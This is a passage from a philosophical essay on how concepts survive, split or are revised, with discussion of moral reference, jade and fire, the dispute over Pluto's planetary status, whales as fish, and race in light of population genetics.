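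If Boyd's account is correct, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets. When a visitor from Earth says it is right to break a promise to save several lives, and a local says it is not, they could both be speaking truly about different things. But Horgan and Timmons think the two clearly disagree about what is right. In Putnam's story, by contrast, once both sides know the chemistry, we can easily accept that the two planets use "water" for different liquids. Horgan and Timmons conclude that "good" and "right" do not refer in the way that "water" does.

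Some defenders of Boyd accept that the visitor and the local disagree but deny that their words must therefore refer to the same property. David Merli argues that they can disagree about what to do, since the promise cannot be both kept and broken. David Copp compares the case with translation, in which we often accept a foreign word as equivalent to ours even if the two don't refer to exactly the same thing. These replies explain the disagreement, but they also allow that the visitor and the local could both be correct about what is "right", which is hard to accept.

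David Brink argues instead that the words refer to the same property. On his view, people on both planets intend their moral words to pick out whatever would justify their conduct to one another, and this shared aim can give the words the same referent. Other philosophers hold that some moral properties are natural candidates for words to refer to, so both communities' words refer to the same one despite their different habits. Brink's view is more attractive, but if he is right, what a moral word refers to depends partly on what people use it for, and not only on samples and causes.

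Janice Dowell doubts that the thought experiment is evidence at all. She argues that knowing English makes people fairly good judges of what English words mean, but not of what words mean in an imaginary language. The catoblepas results give her some support, since people contradicted themselves about an invented animal even in their own language. But the puzzle can also arise on Earth. Two societies could apply "fair" to quite different arrangements, one mostly to equal shares and the other mostly to shares in proportion to work. We would normally say that they disagree about what is fair, even before finding out what shaped their use of the word.

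In 1989, Lewis applied the idea of a near-enough fit to value. He thought that, strictly speaking, nothing could meet every condition people place on a genuine value, so moral error theorists were right that none exist. Loosely speaking, though, the word "value" could still refer to something that meets those conditions imperfectly. He thought the choice between these ways of speaking was mainly a matter of temperament. But it also matters which condition fails. Doctors could go on trying to prevent burns and infections much as before if we found that no single property is common to all harms, but if the best candidate for harm gave nobody any reason to avoid it, calling it "harm" would be much harder to defend.

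## Planets, fish and weeds: categories that split or are kept for human purposes

The concept of jade survived the discovery that jade is not a single substance. Craftsmen in China had been carving jade for thousands of years when the French chemist Alexis Damour showed in 1863 that the word covered two different minerals. Nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, while jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. Both are tough and often green, and both take a good polish. Jewellers went on selling both as jade.

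The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used jade in 1992 to show why scientists should be wary of such concepts. Tests on some samples of a kind are normally evidence about the rest. But if a geologist measured the density of thousands of pieces of jade that all happened to be jadeite, her results would not be evidence about nephrite, which is about a tenth less dense.

Patricia Churchland gives the example of fire, a category that once included burning wood, the sun, lightning and fireflies. Scientists later found that wood burns by combining with oxygen, the sun shines because of nuclear fusion, lightning is air heated by an electric current, and fireflies glow through a reaction that gives off almost no heat. People kept the word "fire" for burning wood and stopped applying it to the others.

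These two concepts probably fared differently because jade buyers want a hard green stone and don't much mind which mineral it is, whereas nobody needed a category that included both hearths and fireflies. Griffiths's complaint about emotion resembles Kim's about jade. Findings about a quick automatic response such as fear may not hold for shame, so psychologists risk drawing wrong conclusions about one from experiments on the other.

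### Why concepts fragment

Taylor and Vickers (2016), in *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism*, say that a concept has fragmented when people assumed that a term had one meaning, found that it has several, none of them privileged, and now use different definitions for different theoretical purposes. They list twenty examples, including species, memory, intelligence, health and acid. Chemists still use several definitions of an acid. Under the oldest of these, an acid releases hydrogen ions in water. Under a second, it gives up a proton to another substance, and under a third, it accepts a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride contains no hydrogen, so it is an acid only under the third.

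They think such cases multiply for the following reasons:

1. Someone asks what x is and offers a definition. Critics find a counterexample, someone else offers a better definition, and critics find a counterexample to that. Taylor and Vickers expect this to go on indefinitely, because hardly any concept has an exact definition. Even "bachelor" does not quite mean "unmarried man", or the Pope would be a bachelor.
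2. Researchers get tired of this and start to judge definitions by their usefulness. A definition that fails in general may still work well for the cases that inspired it.
3. They find that several definitions are useful. As a field grows, its researchers come across new phenomena that are similar enough to the old ones to share their name, but not similar enough to share their explanation.

The concept of a boiled egg has not fragmented, and Taylor and Vickers think this is only because nobody has built theories on it. If they are right, harm is a likely candidate for fragmentation, since doctors, lawyers, economists and moral philosophers all use the concept in their theories. But their examples are mostly concepts that philosophers were already arguing about, so they do not show how often concepts fragment.

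They give two rules of thumb for when to stop using a fragmented term. The case for dropping it is stronger the more roles it plays in theories, and the more an argument's conclusion depends on its exact meaning. Both rules apply to particular debates. Materials scientists, for example, can use "hard" to mean resistant to scratching, denting or breaking. When the difference matters, they can use those more specific terms instead, while other people can still describe a bed as hard.

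Some philosophers would rather keep the term and use it carefully. Marc Ereshefsky once wanted biologists to give up "species", but later decided that the word was too entrenched in textbooks and laws, and that careful biologists could cope with it. Taylor and Vickers doubt that care is enough. They point to the philosopher Mathias Frisch, who stated what he meant by "theory" before arguing that classical electrodynamics is inconsistent, but still got into a largely verbal dispute with critics who meant something slightly different by "classical electrodynamics".

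A vague term can also help researchers find things out. Conix and Chi (2020) describe in *Against Natural Kind Eliminativism* how geneticists used genes to investigate and manipulate living things without a general theory of how organisms develop. "Gene" came to have several meanings, and some philosophers think the friction between these meanings helped biologists understand how they were related. A term that causes trouble in one debate may therefore be worth keeping in the field as a whole.

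### Dropping a category without denying its members

Advice about which words to use does not settle what exists, and Taylor and Vickers say that Churchland's kind of eliminativism is not their subject. Ramsey's contrast between dissolving a category and finding it empty applies here too, since botanists can do without the category of weeds and still see the dandelions in the lawn. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey calls dropping such a category the exact converse of some forms of instrumentalism, on which there are no Xs but it is useful for scientists to go on talking about them. So there are four combinations:

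| | People keep using the concept | People stop using it |
|---|---|---|
| It has members | Water | Weeds, in botany |
| It has no members | The celestial sphere, in navigation | Demons, in medicine |

Navigators can still calculate as if the stars were fixed to a huge sphere around the earth, though they know there isn't one.

Agricultural scientists, unlike botanists, study weeds, and they have found that many grow fast and produce large numbers of seeds that can lie dormant for years. These traits help plants do well in fields that farmers keep digging up. So people can make discoveries about weeds even though they decide which plants to count as weeds. They can also change their minds about whether a plant is a weed. Rye probably began as a weed in fields of wheat and barley, and became a crop when farmers noticed that it survived winters that killed the wheat.

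### Many real ways to classify

The philosopher John Dupré thinks a great many classifications are like this. He calls his view promiscuous realism, and he set it out in 1981 and developed it in *The Disorder of Things* (1993). It is realist because the similarities behind a good classification exist whether or not anyone cares about them. It is promiscuous because there are many such similarities, which group things in different ways. No single grouping is correct for every purpose, so we choose among them according to our interests.

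For example, botanists in 1981 counted onions and garlic as part of the lily family, along with tulips. They had good reasons, but that category doesn't help a cook choosing ingredients. Dupré saw no reason to call the cook's categories less real than the botanist's. Botanists have since moved onions to another family, and cooks haven't had to change their categories.

However, people's interests cannot create the similarities. Poison hemlock belongs to the same botanical family as carrots and parsley, but someone who eats it as they would parsley will be poisoned, whatever their interests are.

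Dupré's view is more convincing for plants than for chemical elements. Jewellers, dentists and electricians want gold for different reasons, but classifying it by its atomic structure works well for all of them. This suggests that users' interests matter more for some categories than for others.

### Planets

The ancient Greeks used "planet" for anything that wandered among the fixed stars, including the sun and the moon. The modern dispute over the word began partly as an administrative problem. In 2005 astronomers discovered Eris, an icy body beyond Neptune with more mass than Pluto. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which approves the names of objects in space, had one procedure for naming small bodies and a different convention for planets, so its leaders thought they had to decide which Eris was.

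At a meeting in Prague in 2006, the IAU's members voted that a planet in the solar system must:

- orbit the sun;
- have enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape; and
- have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

The first condition excludes moons and every planet of another star. The second excludes most asteroids. Pluto and Eris fail the third because they share their region with thousands of other icy bodies, and the IAU called them dwarf planets.

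Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021), in *Moons Are Planets*, think this was entirely a mistake. The IAU's leaders broke its rules by keeping their original proposal secret until the meeting. That proposal classified bodies mostly by their physical nature, which angered specialists in orbits, who wrote a replacement within days. Only a little more than 400 members were still there to vote, and witnesses disagree about whether the margin was comfortable or only about six votes. Some members argued that the public would not accept many planets.

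Metzger and colleagues would instead classify planets by their geology and count moons among them. They say that scientists used the word this way for about three centuries. Galileo needed moons to count as planets, because he used the mountains on our moon to argue that planets are changing, earthlike bodies, and the moons of Jupiter to argue that planets need not circle a single centre. Metzger and colleagues trace the idea of a few orderly planets to the early nineteenth-century public, and say that astronomers adopted it only in the twentieth century. They think geological complexity matters most because it helps to explain how life began.

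Other astronomers want to keep the idea behind the third condition but make it exact. Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024), in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, compare a body's mass with the mass it would need to clear its orbital zone in ten billion years. For anything orbiting the sun, the ratio is:

Π = 807 × m ÷ a^(9/8)

Here m is the body's mass in earth masses, and a is its average distance from the sun as a multiple of the earth's. A body with a ratio above 1 can clear its zone. For the earth, m and a are both 1, so the ratio is 807. Pluto has about 0.0022 of the earth's mass and is about 39.5 times as far from the sun. Since 39.5^(9/8) is about 62.5, its ratio is 807 × 0.0022 ÷ 62.5, or about 0.03. So Pluto has roughly 3 per cent of the mass it would need to clear its zone.

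Critics often object that Earth and Jupiter share their orbits with asteroids, so even these planets have not cleared their neighbourhoods. Margot and colleagues avoid this objection by asking what a body is able to clear rather than what it has cleared so far.

Alan Stern, a co-author of Metzger's who led the first mission to Pluto, complains that the earth would stop being a planet if we moved it to the outer solar system. By this formula, that would happen only very far from the sun, since the earth would still score about 13 at Pluto's distance. But Mercury, with about 5.5 per cent of the earth's mass, would score about 0.7 there and stop being a planet, so Stern is right that location matters.

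The best evidence for using this ratio is that no large body comes near the boundary. Mars has the lowest score of the eight planets, about 54, and the asteroid Ceres has the highest score of the other bodies, about 0.04. In *What is a Planet?*, Soter (2006) had already found gaps of four to five orders of magnitude with other measures of dominance. Round and irregular bodies are not separated by such a gap. Margot and colleagues report that the transition from irregular to round spans about a hundredfold range of mass.

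They also used clustering algorithms, which group objects without anyone labelling them first, and present this as an impartial guide. One algorithm separated the moons from the bodies that orbit the sun, and another run separated the eight planets from the rest. But the researchers chose to use orbits, masses and the ratio above, partly because astronomers can measure these soon after discovering a planet around another star. A geologist would have chosen different measurements. The researchers also admit that a single planetary system is a small sample.

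Metzger's and Margot's groups agree on nearly all the facts about Pluto but disagree about which ones a classification should emphasize. Margot and colleagues object to counting moons as planets partly because Jupiter's moon Io would not have its volcanoes if it orbited the sun directly. Metzger and colleagues could accept that and still say that the volcanoes matter more than the orbit. This is close to what Dupré would expect. Both groups rely on real similarities, though a sharp natural gap supports only one of the two boundaries.

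In *Pluto isn't a planet for the same reason whales aren't fish*, Wong (2026) argues that a body's history should also count towards whether it is a planet. Neptune's gravity kept Pluto and its neighbours so disturbed that they never merged into a full-sized planet. But the IAU's 2018 working definition of planets around other stars applies "no matter how they formed", so a body's history cannot be what makes it a planet in general.

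The dispute continues. In April 2026 NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he was in the camp of "make Pluto a planet again" and wanted Pluto's American discoverer, Clyde Tombaugh, to get the credit he deserved. n-tv's *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026) describes national honour as his main motive. Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*, reports that Stern's definition would include anything massive enough to be round but too light for nuclear fusion, which would give the solar system more than a hundred planets, including the moon. Mike Brown, who led the team that discovered Eris, replies that nobody talked about this definition until Pluto had lost its status.

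The IAU has shown no sign of reopening the question, but its definition has few enthusiasts and new discoveries keep making classification harder. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) describes an object almost as large as Jupiter that astronomers reported in July 2026. It orbits a brown dwarf, a body too heavy to be a planet and too light to be a star, which itself orbits a star. Astronomers were not sure whether to call the object a planet or a moon. In *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status* (Cooper, 2026), the planetary scientist Paul Byrne says that "Nature doesn't care what we call Pluto," though he thinks that Pluto and all the other dwarf planets are planets.

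### Fish

If we exclude whales from the category of fish because of their ancestry, we also have trouble defining fish by ancestry. A lungfish is more closely related to humans than to a trout, and a trout is more closely related to humans than to a shark. So the smallest complete branch of the family tree that contains sharks, trout and lungfish also contains frogs, birds, people and whales. A biologist who wants every group to be a complete branch must either reject fish as a group or count all these animals as fish.

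English speakers once used "fish" for almost anything that lived in water, as the names "jellyfish", "starfish" and "shellfish" still show. In 1758 Linnaeus reclassified whales as mammals because they have warm blood, breathe with lungs and feed their young on milk. He had no theory of common descent, a century before Darwin, but the traits he chose turned out to be good evidence of it.

Ordinary people took longer to stop calling whales fish. In New York in 1818, an inspector, James Maurice, sued a merchant, Samuel Judd, for buying whale oil without paying for the inspection that state law required for fish oil. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that whales are not fish. The jury still found for the inspector, but the legislature soon exempted whale oil.

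Dupré argued in 1999 that biology never forced anyone to stop calling whales fish, because the everyday word "fish" does not name a biological group. That seems right, but people stopped anyway. Yet cooks still call green beans vegetables, although botanists class them as fruits, and Metzger and colleagues point out that the two usages coexist without harming science. One likely reason for the difference is that most people now come across whales in books and films that follow the biologists, but green beans in the kitchen.

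Lawmakers can move a boundary much further. California's law on endangered species protects any native "bird, mammal, fish, amphibian, reptile, or plant", which leaves out insects. When the state's Fish and Game Commission took the first step towards protecting four species of bumblebee, the Almond Alliance and other farm groups sued. In 2022 a state appeals court ruled for the commission, because legislators had defined "fish" elsewhere in the same code to include invertebrates, and bumblebees are invertebrates. The farm groups argued that the definition covered only aquatic invertebrates. The judges replied that the state had already protected a land snail, the Trinity bristle snail, under the same law.

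The court interpreted a definition that applied only to that body of law, and the bees qualified for protection because of how lawmakers had worded it. The legislators could have used an invented word instead of "fish" with the same effect. The ruling is therefore an extreme case of purposes setting a boundary, and it has no bearing on what fish are. Nobody involved thought that bees were similar to fish, and Dupré's realism requires a discovered similarity.

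### Whose purposes

No discovery about plants could show that there are no weeds. If harm, like weed, is a category that depends on people's purposes, it should be just as safe from new facts. Suppose people count an event as a harm because it sets back something that somebody needs or cares about. Even if neuroscientists explained needing and caring in surprising terms, there would still be harms. But we should expect the category's boundary to move as people's purposes change.

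The legal boundary has moved. In 1888 the Privy Council, the highest court of appeal for the British colonies, refused damages to Mary Coultas, an Australian woman who became ill from shock after a train nearly hit her at a crossing. The judges ruled against her partly because they feared that allowing such claims would encourage imaginary ones. By 1901 an English court was willing to allow a claim for illness caused by fright.

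Rye was a weed until farmers began to plant it. Harm is different, because most of us would say that Coultas had been harmed all along, and that the judges of 1888 either failed to see it or decided for practical reasons not to compensate it. So the purposes of the people classifying harm cannot determine what it is, though they may determine which harms a court will compensate.

One way to keep the comparison with weeds is to say that harm depends on the interests of the person affected. A plant is a weed because of a gardener's wishes, regardless of the plant's own welfare, whereas Coultas's illness was a harm to her because of her own interests. This fits Railton's account of a person's good, on which Lonnie can be wrong about what is good for him. It also means that people can draw the boundary of harm in the wrong place.

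Without some such restriction, purposes would protect almost anything. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in Louisiana, proposed a disease called drapetomania, which supposedly made enslaved people run away. People did run away, and slaveholders had a use for a category that treated this as a medical problem. If "disease" simply meant a condition that the classifier wants to get rid of, drapetomania would have been a disease. To deny that it was one, we have to say either that nothing was wrong with the people who fled or that the slaveholders' purposes should not have counted. (The same question arises about race, a category that people have also used for very unequal purposes.)

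This kind of survival may also tell us very little, because a category will last as long as somebody wants it, and that would be true of harm whatever harm turned out to be. A more demanding test is whether a category would be useful to a wide range of actors, which is how the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall defines natural kinds, as Conix and Chi explain. Gold passes easily. Counting a broken leg as a harm probably does too, since a surgeon, an insurer, an employer and a parent all have reason to do so for their different purposes. They might disagree about whether an insult or a lost opportunity is a harm. If so, part of the concept of harm rests on something that people with many different purposes need to track, and part depends more on the purposes of the person using it. We can check this case by case for particular harms.

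Taylor and Vickers suggest a different test, which is to take the word away and see what people can no longer say. They mention "Is Pluto a planet?" as the kind of question that is only about how to use a word. If astronomers banned "planet", they could still agree that Pluto is round and does not dominate its orbit, and they would have little left to argue about except what to print in textbooks. Value concepts are harder to replace, even those that may have split, such as fairness. A court that stopped using "harm" and spoke only of pain, injury and financial loss would still have to decide which of them a defendant must pay for.

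## Race after population genetics

Race, too, is a category people have used for their own purposes, but scientists once thought it marked a deep division in nature. Geneticists have since measured how far it does, and agree on most of the results. Philosophers who accept those results still disagree about whether races exist.

### The older concept

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race* lists five things that people once believed about races. Each race had a biological basis, which all its members and nobody else shared, and which parents passed on to their children. Each race came from a particular part of the world. Its biological basis showed in skin colour, hair and bones, and perhaps also in intelligence and conduct. Philosophers call the belief in such inherited essences racialism.

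Many writers also ranked the races. In 1754 Hume wrote that he suspected all other races of being "naturally inferior to whites", though he later limited the remark to Black people. In 1916 the American writer Madison Grant argued for strict segregation and a ban on interracial marriage. Thirty American states had such bans at one time, and the Supreme Court struck down the last in 1967.

These writers never agreed on how many races there were. The French traveller François Bernier proposed four or five in 1684, and put most Europeans in the same race as North Africans, Persians and many Indians. Kant counted four. The anatomist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach counted four and later five, distinguishing them mainly by their skulls. Others divided Europeans alone into Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean races. If there were sharp natural boundaries between races, we might expect more agreement about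 where they are.

In the early twentieth century the anthropologist Franz Boas showed that even skulls were a poor guide to race, because the American-born children of immigrants tended to have larger skulls than their European-born parents. He attributed this to better food. Ashley Montagu later argued that a trait such as dark skin can result from different genetic changes in different people, so it need not be a sign of common descent. His efforts led to a 1950 UNESCO statement that denied that race has a biological foundation.

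### How much variation lies between races

By 1972 biologists could detect many genetic differences directly, by testing proteins in people's blood. Lewontin (1972), in *The Apportionment of Human Diversity*, used published results for 17 genes to estimate how much of human genetic variation lies between races. He sorted well over a hundred populations into seven races, mostly along conventional lines.

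Lewontin's measure of diversity is zero if everyone has the same variant of a gene. If there are two variants, it reaches its maximum of 1 when they are equally common. For haptoglobin, a blood protein with two variants, he found:

- 0.994 when he pooled all the populations;
- 0.938, on average, within a race; and
- 0.888, on average, within a single population, such as the Danes or the Zulu.

Diversity within single populations made up 89 per cent of the total (0.888 out of 0.994). Differences between populations of the same race added 5 per cent, and differences between races added the remaining 6 per cent. Averaged over all 17 genes, the three shares were 85.4, 8.3 and 6.3 per cent.

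Lewontin's figure for the share of genetic variation within populations has held up well. Novembre reports that later studies, using other kinds of genetic data, put it at 80 to 95 per cent. The share between races is less certain, because it depends on which populations researchers assign to which race. One later study put it at about twice Lewontin's figure. Winther (2021), in *Apportionment Check and Recalculation*, redid Lewontin's calculations, found errors for every gene, and concluded that he had understated the share between races even on his own data.

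Some traits also differ between groups much more than the average trait does. For the Duffy blood group, 26 per cent of the diversity lay between races, and for skin colour, about 91 per cent of the variation lies between populations. Lewontin thought that people overestimate racial differences because they judge by skin, hair and faces, and later work on skin colour supports him. People chose such traits because they distinguish groups, so they are a poor guide to how much groups differ in other traits.

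He ended by saying that racial classification had "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance".

### Many weak clues

Edwards (2003), in *Human genetic diversity*, accepted Lewontin's statistics but rejected this conclusion. He thought Lewontin had made an old mistake, which was to look at genes one at a time and ignore what they reveal together. A simple example shows what he meant:

1. Suppose a gene has two variants, plus and minus, and each person carries one copy. In population A, 30 per cent of people have plus. In population B, which is the same size, 70 per cent do.
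2. The variance of a yes-or-no trait is the share of people who have it times the share who don't. Within each population that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In the two populations combined, half the people have plus, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
3. So 0.21 ÷ 0.25, or 84 per cent, of the variation lies within populations, close to Lewontin's figure. If we guess that everyone with plus comes from B and everyone with minus from A, we will be wrong 30 per cent of the time.
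4. Now suppose there are 100 such genes. For each of them, 84 per cent of the variation still lies within populations. But people from A have about 30 pluses on average and people from B about 70, with a standard deviation of only 4.6. If we assign everyone with more than 50 pluses to B, we will misplace fewer than one person in 50,000.

The genes jointly indicate which population a person comes from because they are correlated in the combined population. Someone with many pluses probably comes from B and is therefore likely to have a plus for the next gene too. Edwards showed that the method works even if nobody has labelled the populations beforehand, because people from the same population match at more genes than people from different populations do.

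His example puts 16 per cent of the variation between the two groups, which makes classification easier than it would be with Lewontin's figure of about 6 per cent between races. With 6 per cent, the shares with plus in the two groups would be roughly 37 and 63 per cent, and counting 100 genes would still misplace only about one person in 200.

Lewontin and Edwards were answering different questions, as Novembre argues. We can predict very little about a typical gene from someone's race, but if we know hundreds of their genes, we can often tell where their ancestors lived.

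But being able to sort people into groups doesn't show that the groups are important. In 1976 Richard Spielman and Peter Smouse used several genes at once to assign people in the Amazon to their home villages. They did better than chance, though nobody would conclude that each village was a race.

### Clusters and gradients

A year before Edwards's paper, a team led by the geneticist Noah Rosenberg had tried this kind of sorting on real people. They examined 377 stretches of DNA in 1,056 people from 52 populations. A computer program then sorted the people into clusters by genetic similarity, using no information about where they came from. The researchers chose the number of clusters. When they chose five, the clusters largely matched Africa; Europe with western and southern Asia; East Asia; Oceania; and the Americas.

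In the same data, 93 to 95 per cent of the genetic variation was within populations. Nearly half of the variants the team found more than once appeared in every major region, and only 7 per cent were confined to one region. The program found its clusters by adding up small differences in how common the variants were.

With two clusters, the program contrasted Africa with the Americas and assigned many other people partly to each. With six, it usually separated out the Kalash, a small, isolated group in northwest Pakistan, but it would be odd to conclude that there are six human races and that the Kalash are one of them.

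David Serre and Svante Pääbo objected in 2004 that the clusters might result from uneven sampling. If genes change gradually across a continent and researchers sample only the two ends, they will seem to find two distinct groups. Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues (2005), in *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design*, tested this by running the program more than 360,000 times, using different subsets of people and a larger set of 993 markers. How evenly the people were spread geographically made little difference to the clusters.

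Rosenberg and his co-authors also found that genetic distance between populations mostly rises smoothly with geographical distance, but jumps slightly at oceans, the Himalayas and the Sahara. Crossing one of these barriers adds about as much genetic distance as travelling 3,100 kilometres without crossing one. Geographical distance alone accounted for 69 per cent of the differences in their analysis, and adding the barriers raised this only to 73 per cent. So there are both gradients and clusters, but the gradients account for much more of the differences. They added that their results were not evidence for any particular concept of "biological race".

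Few people in this debate still dispute the main measurements. Rosenberg even co-wrote *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin's apportionment of human diversity* (Edge, Ramachandran and Rosenberg), which calls Lewontin's result indispensable for describing human genetic variation.

### Five verdicts

Philosophers have drawn very different conclusions from these facts:

| | Verdict | Premise it depends on |
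|---|---|---|
| Appiah and Zack | There are no races | A race would need an inherited essence, or at least something close to what people expect of races |
| Hardimon | Races exist in a minimal sense | The concept needs only visible differences that go with geographical ancestry |
| Spencer | In one American sense, races are genetic populations | Official US categories match groups that biologists have good reason to use |
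| Haslanger | Races are real social groups | A race is a group that people rank by supposed bodily signs of ancestry |
| Mallon | The dispute is largely about how to talk | All sides accept nearly the same facts |

Anthony Appiah and Naomi Zack argue that nothing fits the old description of race. They also consider whether "race" might refer to something people had misunderstood, such as populations that mostly marry among themselves. Appiah points out that the Amish might then count as a race while Black Americans would not, which he thinks is too far from what people mean by the word. He later gave more weight to racial identities, which shape how people live even though the biology behind them is false.

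Michael Hardimon separates the old concept of race from a minimal one, according to which people differ in shape and colour in ways that correspond to where their ancestors lived. That is plainly true and involves no ranking of people, so this is a case of revision. Hardimon also thinks we need separate concepts for the old racialist idea, for populations with a genetic basis, and for social groups, so his view includes some fragmentation. The weakness of the minimal concept is that little follows from it, which makes it hard to see why anyone would have fought over it.

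Quayshawn Spencer makes a stronger biological claim. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the racial categories for the census, long used five: American Indian, Asian, Black, Pacific Islander and White. Spencer argues that these categories match the five continental populations of population genetics, and that the populations are real because successful biology uses them. He doesn't think this is the only meaning of "race".

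The OMB's categories match the five genetic clusters imperfectly. The OMB counts people with origins in India and Pakistan as Asian, but the five-cluster analysis grouped most of the Pakistani populations with Europeans. The official categories can also change for reasons unrelated to genetics. In 2024 the OMB separated Middle Eastern and North African people from White and gave Hispanic or Latino the same status as the other categories. Spencer can reply that he was describing the earlier categories, but then the meaning he identified may not last long.

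The philosopher Philip Kitcher noticed that social rules can produce biological groups. If people refuse to marry across a racial line for long enough, the groups on either side may become genetically distinct populations, even if the line was arbitrary at first.

Sally Haslanger thinks races are social. In her account, people belong to a race if others see or imagine bodily signs that their ancestors came from a certain region, if those signs mark them as people who ought to have a lower or higher social position, and if this helps keep them there. It follows that a society without racial hierarchy would have no races. Chike Jeffers objects that people might still belong to Black culture and value it after racism had ended. Joshua Glasgow objects that if every social practice disappeared but the visible differences remained, we would still call the groups races.

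Mallon (2006), in *'Race'*, argues that most of this is not a disagreement about what exists. Everyone in the debate rejects inherited essences and accepts that people classify one another by looks and ancestry, that this classification has done great damage, and that human populations were once more isolated than they are now. They reach different verdicts by adding different theories of reference or different descriptions of what "race" means. (Some philosophers think that a word can have more than one kind of reference, which would make this even easier.)

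Mallon illustrates this with compensation for past violations of civil rights. Someone who thinks races are real can say that Black Americans are owed compensation, while someone who thinks they are not can say that it is owed to people whom others have classified as black. Both would be recommending the same policy for the same people. Mallon concludes that we should decide how to use the word "race" by asking practical and moral questions, such as whether it helps researchers, whether it encourages racism, and how much people value the identities that go with it.

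Mallon seems right about Appiah and Haslanger, who could agree on nearly every fact about an American city and still disagree about whether it contained races. He is less convincing about Spencer, because we can check whether official racial categories match genetic populations, and the answer doesn't depend on how we want to use the word "race".

### Current practice

Geneticists have to choose how to describe the people they study, whatever philosophers conclude about race. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies advised them not to use race as a proxy for genetic variation, and not to infer anyone's genetic ancestry group from their race. It also warned against treating groups as uniform, sharply separate or fixed, and recommended that researchers choose descriptions to suit the study and explain their choice. In many studies they can measure how similar people's DNA is and leave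 race out. But race can be useful in research on health inequalities, because it may show who has been exposed to discrimination.

That last recommendation treats race like a purpose-relative category. The committee asked researchers to stop using race as a proxy for something they could measure better in another way, but it didn't ask them to stop recording it.

Using race as a proxy can do serious damage. In 2009 American doctors adopted a formula that used a blood test to estimate how well a patient's kidneys worked, and raised the estimate by 16 per cent if the patient was Black. Patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 before the adjustment would have been given about 21, and would have had to get sicker before the waiting time began. Kidney specialists replaced the formula in 2021 with one that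 ignores race, and in 2023 the American transplant network told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whose start had been delayed by the old formulas.

Ian Hacking defended recruiting Black bone marrow donors because a Black patient is more likely to find a match among them. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts worries that racial categories in medicine encourage people to believe in racial essences again. Both could be right, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk may depend on how the categories are used.

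In 2025 geneticists at the US National Institutes of Health reported on the DNA of more than 200,000 Americans in All of Us, a national research programme. Within each racial group they found gradients of ancestry rather than neat clusters. Two people who tick the same box for race may therefore have very different ancestry, which gives researchers another reason to follow the committee's advice.

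In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that, without citing any new genetic finding, criticised a Smithsonian exhibition for promoting the view that race is a social construct and not a biological reality.

### Moral reasons in the verdict

Lewontin also had moral reasons for his verdict. In the last paragraph of his paper, he called racial classification "positively destructive of social and human relations" before adding that it had no scientific value. Edwards accused Lewontin of attacking classification for social reasons, but he also gave his own moral warning. He said it is dangerous to base human equality on biological similarity, because any difference scientists discover will then look like an argument for inequality.

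Edwards was right about this, and his warning strengthens the moral case against racism, because nobody's rights should depend on whether the share of variation between races is 6 per cent or 12. But Lewontin was not wrong to mention social damage, since he was recommending that people stop using a classification and the damage it does is relevant to that. Mentioning it would have been a mistake only if concern about the damage had influenced his figures, and other researchers who repeated the work with new data found much the same share of variation within populations.

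People who accept all the main genetic findings still have to decide which of their old beliefs about race were essential to the concept. They seem to decide partly by considering what would happen if others went on using the concept. The case of witches was simpler, because once people accepted that nobody could kill by cursing, there was little left to argue about.

We should expect at least as much disagreement about harm and fairness as about race. Two people could agree on everything that happened to a patient, including what she felt and wanted, and still disagree about whether she was harmed. But two features of the debate about race don't apply to harm and fairness.

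Racial classification can survive without the ranking of races. Hardimon can drop the claims of superiority and keep a thin but true description of how people look and where their ancestors came from. If we took the evaluation out of fairness, we might be left with a description of who got what, but it would no longer be a concept of fairness.

The other is that people could judge the concept of race without relying on it. They asked whether it was harmful or unfair, and neither question required them to assume that races exist. Someone who proposed dropping the concept of harm because it does harm would still be relying on that concept. They could object instead that it makes people miserable, but they would still need some way to say that this was bad. Mallon's two statements about compensation show the same difference. The second includes no claim that races exist, but both include the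 claim that something is owed.

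## How much a list of past cases can show

Philosophers often discuss water, phlogiston, witches, planets and race, but they did not choose these concepts at random, so the concepts may not be typical. Philosophers of science have argued for decades over whether we can infer the fate of present theories from the fate of past ones.

### Twelve abandoned theories

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam, Richard Boyd and others defended scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are approximately true and that their main terms refer to real things. They argued that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied that many theories had succeeded although their main terms referred to nothing. His twelve examples included phlogiston, caloric, vital forces and crystal spheres, all mentioned earlier. The others were the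 humours of ancient medicine, the effluvia that supposedly caused static electricity, heat as vibration, Noah's flood as a cause in geology, circular inertia, spontaneous generation, and two ethers, one for light and one for electromagnetism.

Some of these theories were very successful. For example, Fresnel's theory of light waves in an ether implied that the shadow of a small disc has a bright spot at its centre. Hardly anyone expected this, but experimenters found the spot.

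Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose terms refer to real things, there were "half a dozen" successful ones whose terms mostly do not. He introduced this ratio with "I daresay" and admitted that a proper test would require examining far more of the historical record.

Philosophers often use his list to argue that most successful theories of the past were false, so most of today's probably are too. This argument is called the pessimistic induction. Putnam had already worried in 1978 that no term in current science would turn out to refer, "except maybe observation terms". That exception matters here because "water" and "hunger" are closer to observation terms than "ether" is.

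It is unclear whether Laudan meant to make a forecast. If he only wanted to show that a theory can succeed even if its terms don't refer to anything, one good counterexample was enough. A forecast would require the proportion of successful theories that failed in this way, which his list was not designed to supply. The list also covers theories rather than concepts, and a concept can survive after its theory is rejected. Doctors gave up the theory of the four humours but kept the concept of blood, one of those humours.

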